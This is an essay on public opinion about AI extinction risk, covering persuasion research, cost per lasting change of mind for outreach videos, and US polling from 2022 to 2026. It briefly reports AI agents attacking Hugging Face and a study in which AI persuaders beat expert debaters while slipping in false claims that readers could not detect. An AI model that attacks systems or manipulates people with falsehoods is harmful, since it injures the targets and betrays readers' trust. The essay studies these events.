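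In *The Al Gore Effect*, Grant Jacobsen (2011) studied whether the film *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy voluntary carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema that showed it, relative to areas further away. The two kinds of area had followed similar patterns at other times, so the film was probably responsible. However, there was some evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film were less likely to buy them again a year later.

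Jacobsen's method would suit AI campaigns. He didn't have to ask people how they felt, which avoids demand effects (people giving the answers they think a researcher wants), and the comparison areas showed roughly what would have happened without the film. A campaign could advertise a video in randomly chosen towns and compare how many letters representatives receive from those towns and from the others.

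### Why the messenger matters

Chris, a 33-year-old on the November march in London, admitted that his fears sounded "very science fiction", but added that many experts were warning that AI could pass human level within a year or two. Like him, most people have to rely on experts for technical subjects, so campaigners care a great deal about who gives the warnings.

Scientists and company insiders both offer knowledge, but an engineer who says that his employer's product could be disastrous also seems to be speaking against his own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) tested whether this makes a speaker more persuasive in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Participants read an argument that courts should have either more power or less, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded few people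 when he argued for less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

Politicians use insiders in this way. In November 2026 a congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists at leading AI companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026)). But such a warning persuades only listeners who believe the insider has something to lose by giving it. People who think talk of dangerous machines helps companies advertise the power of their products will discount it. Insiders also disagree, and a colleague at the same company can reassure the public with equal authority.

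A third kind of messenger is someone the audience sees as one of its own. In *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change*, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) gave Americans corrections from different speakers. Republican speakers, who were contradicting their party's usual position, were the most likely to persuade people to accept the scientific consensus. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*. For a month, they showed online videos to people in two competitive congressional districts, using speakers chosen to appeal to conservatives. Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points.

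MIRI has reached a similar conclusion from experience. Its staff feel that people take the danger more seriously when they hear about it through channels they already trust, and the institute planned to spend 2026 helping other people raise the alarm. One of them was Senator Bernie Sanders. According to yomoyomo, Sanders posted a video in March 2026 of his visit to Yudkowsky, Soares and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in Berkeley. Sanders's staff asked why people couldn't simply turn the machine off. Many viewers would have asked the same question, and hearing the objection and the reply together gives them some instruction along with the persuasion.

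### When the experts disagree

Telling people what experts believe seems an easy way to use the authority of science, and Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) made the case for it in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. Most Americans underestimated how much climate scientists agree. Participants who read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate raised their estimate of agreement by about 13 points. The researchers theorize that people first correct this estimate, then become more convinced, more worried and more supportive of action.

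The later steps are much weaker than the first. In *A 27-country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the message on more than 10,000 people. It improved their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but raised belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and worry by 0.05, and it did not directly increase support for public action. A randomly chosen person who read the message would give a higher estimate of agreement than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 63% of the time, but would be more worried only about 51% of the time. People learned what scientists think, which is valuable in itself, but mostly kept their own views.

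Campaigners can't cite an expert consensus on superintelligence like the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of about 2,800 AI researchers, the median chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% on one version of the question. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A campaigner could therefore accurately write that almost half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, while a sceptic could accurately write that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance, and readers would come away with different impressions.

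AI safety specialists are also divided. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that plenty of people who joined the field after MIRI set out its basic story did not accept it. An insider who speaks for "the experts" on whether everyone will die overstates their agreement.

The climate message works by correcting an underestimate, so a similar message about AI should have the opposite effect on people who overestimate how worried experts are. An honest summary of expert opinion would make them better informed but less concerned. This may be why the argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts experiment.

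### AI as the persuader

Campaigners may soon be able to use AI to answer each reader's objections individually. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted June 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

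| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

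The AI's main advantage appears to be volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only matched the coached group. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views shifted better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was giving them false information.

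The AI also persuaded people to give more than canvassers from a fundraising firm did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of the change had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Participants who answered again about the policy issues did so a median of ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation. Earlier follow-ups of conversations with persuasive AI took place after only one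 or two months. Over a longer period, campaigners may keep much less than half of what they gain. Repeated conversations might preserve more, but nobody has tested that here.

People who fear AI could use it to warn the public. One advantage is that a chatbot could explain why a machine might resist being switched off and then address whatever the reader finds implausible, which a short video can't do. An AI told to present both sides could even provide direct instruction to millions of people.

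A campaigner who uses an AI told to persuade would have to check its claims, about 37 per conversation, because readers can't reliably detect the false ones. His opponents can use the same method, and so can the companies that build the models, which could decide which positions their systems will argue for, including positions on their own regulation. A campaigner who warns that machines may manipulate people would also look hypocritical if he hid that a machine was writing his messages. He has little reason to hide it, because in earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

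The larger obstacle is getting people's attention. Participants received about £12 an hour, or roughly £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. Even if 5% of adults had such a conversation and the lasting effect were 1.9 points, average agreement among all adults would rise by less than 0.1 points.

### What one lasting change costs

Suppose a campaign pays $0.10 for each completed view of a video, 5% of viewers change their minds, and 30% of those changes last. The cost of one lasting change is

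$$\frac{\$0.10}{0.05 \times 0.30} \approx \$6.70$$

Published figures can replace these invented ones, although they come from different studies. The best cost figures come from Chen and Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). For each channel, they multiplied views by video length and by the share of a video that people watch, usually about a third. They then divided the result by costs, including the value of unpaid work. They estimated that Rob Miles had spent about $1 million over ten years for 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 3 cents a minute. Advertising a video on YouTube costs about 12 cents a minute, excluding the cost of making it.

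Their headline figure is much more flattering, because they also adjusted for quality:

> quality-adjusted minutes = minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

"Audience" measures how influential the viewers are. It averages 1 for a random sample of humanity and might reach a billion for the president of the United States. "Fidelity" covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. "Alignment" runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. On this scale, good channels deliver 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Miles's unadjusted figure is about 32. Much of his apparent advantage over advertising therefore comes from scores that Chen and Abramovitch chose, though they invite readers to substitute their own. The alignment score also makes this a measure of persuasion, since a clear and accurate video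 that left viewers calmer could score below zero.

The data are also rough. One creator replied that the estimates understated the viewing time of his short videos tenfold and overstated his costs. He calculated that he produced 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with the original estimate of 18. He also suspected that some podcasts had bought many of their views through advertising, because very few viewers had clicked "like".

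Even perfect viewing data would not show a video's effect on its viewers. Percy, a commenter on the analysis, objected that YouTube provides no information on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or did anything differently. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes are the wrong measure for anyone who wants people to act. Yet funders already use minutes: Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises a three-month programme for twenty video-makers as "attention arbitrage", at about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar.

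Estimates of the effects therefore have to come from other sources. The share of people who raised their estimate of the risk, minus the share who lowered it, was 5% in the AI Impacts experiment and 26% at Harvard. To estimate how much of the effect lasts, one can use either the 14% of the AI's effect that remained in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues or the half that the Existential Risk Observatory cites. The table applies these figures to ten minutes of viewing.

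| Assumptions | Cost of ten minutes | Net share moved | Share lasting | Cost of one lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | $0.10 | 5% | 30% | $6.70 |
| Established channel, cautious | $0.32 | 5% | 14% | $46 |
| YouTube advertising, cautious | $1.20 | 5% | 14% | $171 |
| Established channel, hopeful | $0.32 | 26% | 50% | $2.50 |

The highest figure is nearly seventy times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how many viewers change their minds and for how long, and no video channel has measured either. The hopeful row also assumes that people watching at home react like an audience that chose to spend an evening with Soares.

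MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026. If it spent all of this on videos at $46 per lasting change of mind, it would change about 70,000 minds, or 0.03% of American adults. At $2.50 each, it would change 1.3 million, or about 0.5%. Both totals count every view as a new person, so regular viewers are counted more than once.

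## How public opinion moved, and what moved it

If MIRI's outreach changed the minds of half a percent of American adults, a national poll could not detect it, because the margin of error is usually two to four points. American opinion of AI has shifted by much more than that since 2022, but the shift is hard to attribute to campaigners, because in the same years people also started using AI, read about accidents and heard engineers warn about their own work.

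### One question over four years

To measure a trend, pollsters have to ask the same question in the same words. Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI is rare. The main American exception is from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew used a longer wording in 2021, when 37% were more concerned, so the strictly comparable series starts in December 2022.

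| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose from 38% to 52% between the top and bottom rows, but the whole rise came within about eight months. Concern has since stayed within two points, a variation that could be sampling error. Ipsos (2026) found much the same in its survey of 32 countries. Attitudes there shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023, which Ipsos connects with ChatGPT, and have barely changed since.

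Pew's question, however, doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer both times. Some specific worries have grown while the overall balance stayed level. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%.

Quinnipiac University found a later rise in concern when it asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. The share who expect AI to reduce job opportunities also rose from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Quinnipiac may have picked up a shift that Pew missed because Pew lets people say they are equally concerned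 and excited, while Quinnipiac's respondents have to choose between harm and good or decline to answer.

None of these questions mentions machines more intelligent than people, so the answers can't separate fear of such machines from worry about jobs.

### Worry about the end of humanity

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked a question closer to the subject: how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) found that about 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned in November 2023. A year later the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The fall is larger than chance would usually produce, and it came in a year when AI systems improved quickly. The warnings of spring 2023 may have faded from memory. YouGov (2025) then found that concern rose again between March and the middle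 of 2025.

By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity depended heavily on politics. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. Conservatives may have become less worried in 2024 and then more worried again, so their similar figures for 2023 and 2026 don't prove that nothing affected their views.

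This split seems recent. In June 2025, Pew found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned about AI in daily life, at 50% and 51% (Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October found a similar gap, with 64% of all adults saying AI is developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

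Kahan's theory predicts such a split once people can tell which position their side holds. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. But Steve Bannon, who is also on the right, wants federal action too, so the positions don't divide cleanly between the two sides. The three pollsters asked about different things, so only YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives show the gap opening on a single question.

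### Four polls that do not make a trend

Journalists often quote a single striking figure about extinction. Four of these figures, in order of date, show what happens when someone reads them as a trend.

| Date | Pollster | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | Somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
| May to June 2026 | The Argument | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
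| September 2026 | Politico/Public First | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences in the questions explain these results better than changes in opinion do, since it is hard to believe that fear of extinction halved in eight months and then nearly tripled in four. A woman who consistently puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably tell Politico that the risk is moderate and tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned. But she would not call extinction likely, so she would count as worried in two of the four polls.

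The samples also differ. The 27% comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the detailed answers. Of those adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. People with no firm opinion may well pick "moderate" because it sounds sensible, and without the "moderate" answers the total falls from 63% to 37%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) blurred this further by reporting that about two-thirds of respondents warned of moderate risk, which combines those who chose that answer with those who were more alarmed.

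Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the mildest wording. Respondents were asked how concerned they were that future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". 73% were concerned, and just over half of those were very concerned.

### When pollsters asked and what had happened

Americans had several new reasons to worry about AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. According to OpenAI's incident report, its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In early September, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, warning that AI could be on course to wipe out humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and other company leaders backed a slower pace.

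The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos question about whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society, which pollsters repeated during this period. Setting the polls beside the events makes it easier to see which polls could have registered a change in opinion.

| 2026 | Event | Polling |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | | Quinnipiac: 55% expect more harm than good |
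| 22–28 June | | Pew: 52% more concerned than excited |
| 11–16 July | Hugging Face attack and its disclosure | |
| August | OpenAI and outside investigators report on the attack | Reuters/Ipsos: 36% see a negative effect |
| Early September | Anthropic researcher resigns | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | |
| 13–15 September | | Politico: 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| 17–20 September | | Reuters/Ipsos: 39% see a negative effect |
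| 30 September | | Quinnipiac publishes: 53% expect more harm than good |

Pew finished surveying two weeks before the attack, so its series can't show any effect of the summer's events. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked its core questions in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July, and the second round was still under way when the news came out. Only people who answered in the last four days of that round could have read Hugging Face's disclosure, and people who answer a survey late may differ from those who answer at once.

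Reuters/Ipsos found its highest negative figure since it began asking in March, but the three-point rise could be due to chance. With 1,277 respondents, and assuming a similar number in August, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points between two polls. Quinnipiac asked about harm before and after all these events and found little change, which is fairly good evidence that neither the attack nor the warnings made Americans expect much more harm in their daily lives. Quinnipiac's question would not show whether they had become more afraid for humanity.

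### Four possible causes

Using AI might have made people more worried about it. In one poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them (YouGov). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in July 2026. If new users became as worried as existing ones, this 22-point rise alone would increase the share of adults concerned about extinction by about 6 points (0.22 × 26).

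The comparison is weak evidence that using AI causes worry, because young people may both use AI more and worry more for other reasons. Pew's general measure of concern barely changed as AI use spread. Wider use also does not easily explain why the net increase in fear of extinction since 2023 is among liberals, unless conservatives avoided AI or reacted to it differently.

When Quinnipiac asked respondents in September to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. Incidents are still a natural explanation for fear of losing control, since the attack on Hugging Face gave people a real example. Someone who learns of such an attack by AI agents may also blame the company that failed to contain them, and conclude that it needs better rules.

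Warnings from insiders reached a large audience. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. Yet 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Listeners may believe a distrusted executive who seems to speak against his own interest, as participants in Walster's experiment believed the criminal, or they may already have agreed with him. The Politico poll began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, but without a poll from the week before, it cannot measure the essay's effect.

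That poll also covered Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax reports that between 55% and 65% of people in the six countries saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. American campaigns and party politics therefore probably don't fully explain these answers. The warnings reached a worldwide audience, but so did ChatGPT and several decades of films about robots. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, mentioned *The Terminator* when discussing AI.

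The timing of changes in opinion supports organized campaigns less than the other explanations. Concern rose from 50% to 52% between Pew's surveys of June 2025 and June 2026, a period that included the release of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026 in how Americans expected AI to affect the economy, though even a successful campaign about extinction might not change those expectations. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise did occur over a period that included the book and the statement. But in the same year many more people came to expect job losses, and 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. These worries alone could make someone expect more harm than good from AI.

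Campaigns may still have worked indirectly. A researcher who resigns over extinction risk may have learned the argument from a campaigner, and a campaigner will then cite the resignation. If a newspaper covers both the resignation and the campaign, a reader who becomes worried cannot tell which one convinced her.

The same difficulty affects the one large shift in Pew's series. Between December 2022 and August 2023, millions of people tried ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. Ipsos found that opinion moved at about the same time in many countries, which makes the spread of ChatGPT a strong candidate for the cause. This finding doesn't rule out the warnings, because ChatGPT also made editors want to print them.

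### What would separate them

A research group could learn more from the next event by asking the same question every week, starting before anything happens. It would need a large sample. Suppose 39% of people are worried and an event raises this to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each round must be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.39 \times 0.61 + 0.42 \times 0.58)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

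That is more than three times the Reuters/Ipsos sample. Surveying the same people each time would reduce the number needed, because researchers could compare each person's new answer with their earlier one.

The group would also have to ask who had heard of the event. In a hypothetical example, concern rises from 40% to 48% among people who heard about a resignation and from 38% to 41% among people who didn't. The resignation might then account for 5 of the 8 points, since both groups experienced whatever else happened that week. This estimate assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But people who follow AI news closely may have been growing more worried anyway, which several earlier rounds of polling would show.

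Even weekly polling would have struggled to separate the effects of the resignation and Amodei's essay, which came only days apart in September. Researchers would have needed daily interviews or an experiment that showed each piece of news to a separate group. They could also have asked about something the news should not affect, such as concern about nuclear weapons. If that concern rose too, people had probably become gloomier in general.

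### Countries where people have heard more

Pew's survey of 37 countries found that concern about AI tends to be higher where awareness of it is higher. This comparison can't establish that learning the facts makes people worry. Richer countries may have both more AI products and more newspapers that print bad news about them. Worry may also lead people to read more about AI. And people who have never heard of AI can't easily be worried about it, so reported concern will be lower in countries with many such people, whatever the rest think.

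Patterns between countries may also reverse within them. In Pew's earlier study of 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that people with less education and people who used the internet less were especially likely to be in this group. They have probably heard less about AI than others in their country. South Korea also fits the pattern between countries poorly. It is one of the best-connected countries, but only 16% of its people were more concerned than excited, compared with about half of Americans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

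People who know more about AI are also divided. In the YouGov poll of late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of Americans overall. But in a Pew survey that year, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public (The Next Web (2026)). Neither comparison shows what an ordinary person would think after learning more.

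Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) compared answers to a question asked in 2020, 2024 and 2026, and found more people seeing AI as a risk and fewer seeing it as a benefit. Its chart heading attributes the shift to Americans learning more. Americans have certainly heard more about AI, but answers to an opinion question don't measure what they learned.

### Worried people with other priorities

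In the survey that Jain describes, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, only about one in thirteen named AI. The rest of that group made up exactly a quarter of all voters.

The title of Jain's piece says these voters "don't care", which goes too far. The survey lists only two issues per voter, so someone who ranks AI third, after prices and health care, looks the same as someone who never thinks about it. Some voters may expect extinction long after the next election, or doubt that a politician could prevent it. Theusch said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Others may have said "likely" without thinking about what extinction would mean. Each explanation calls for a different response from campaigners, but the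 survey can't be used to distinguish between them.

AI ranks much higher when pollsters ask about a longer period. Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, and just over a third included AI development, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). Jain's survey covered different countries and offered a different number of choices, so the gap between 6% and a third can't be attributed to the time period alone. Still, the results suggest that people can see AI as a coming problem without wanting to vote on it now.

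Worried people also keep using AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67% of Americans had used it at least a few times in the past month, although the public outlook was negative. In the Rutgers data, 27% use it every day, yet fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Using AI while worrying about it can be consistent, because one person who gives up a chatbot does nothing to slow AI's development and may fall behind at work. Social media also remains popular, although more than half of Americans think it has harmed society (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* (2026)).

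Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternatives a pollster offers. When Politico asked Americans to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some of the respondents who told Politico they wanted a pause would probably have chosen slowing down if it had been an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

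Competition with other countries divides people further. Trump's voters split 44% to 40% in favour of a pause, and nearly half of them thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. Yet when Reuters/Ipsos asked all adults to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world. Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could cite these figures, but they don't show how many people would still support a slowdown if a rival refused to join it.
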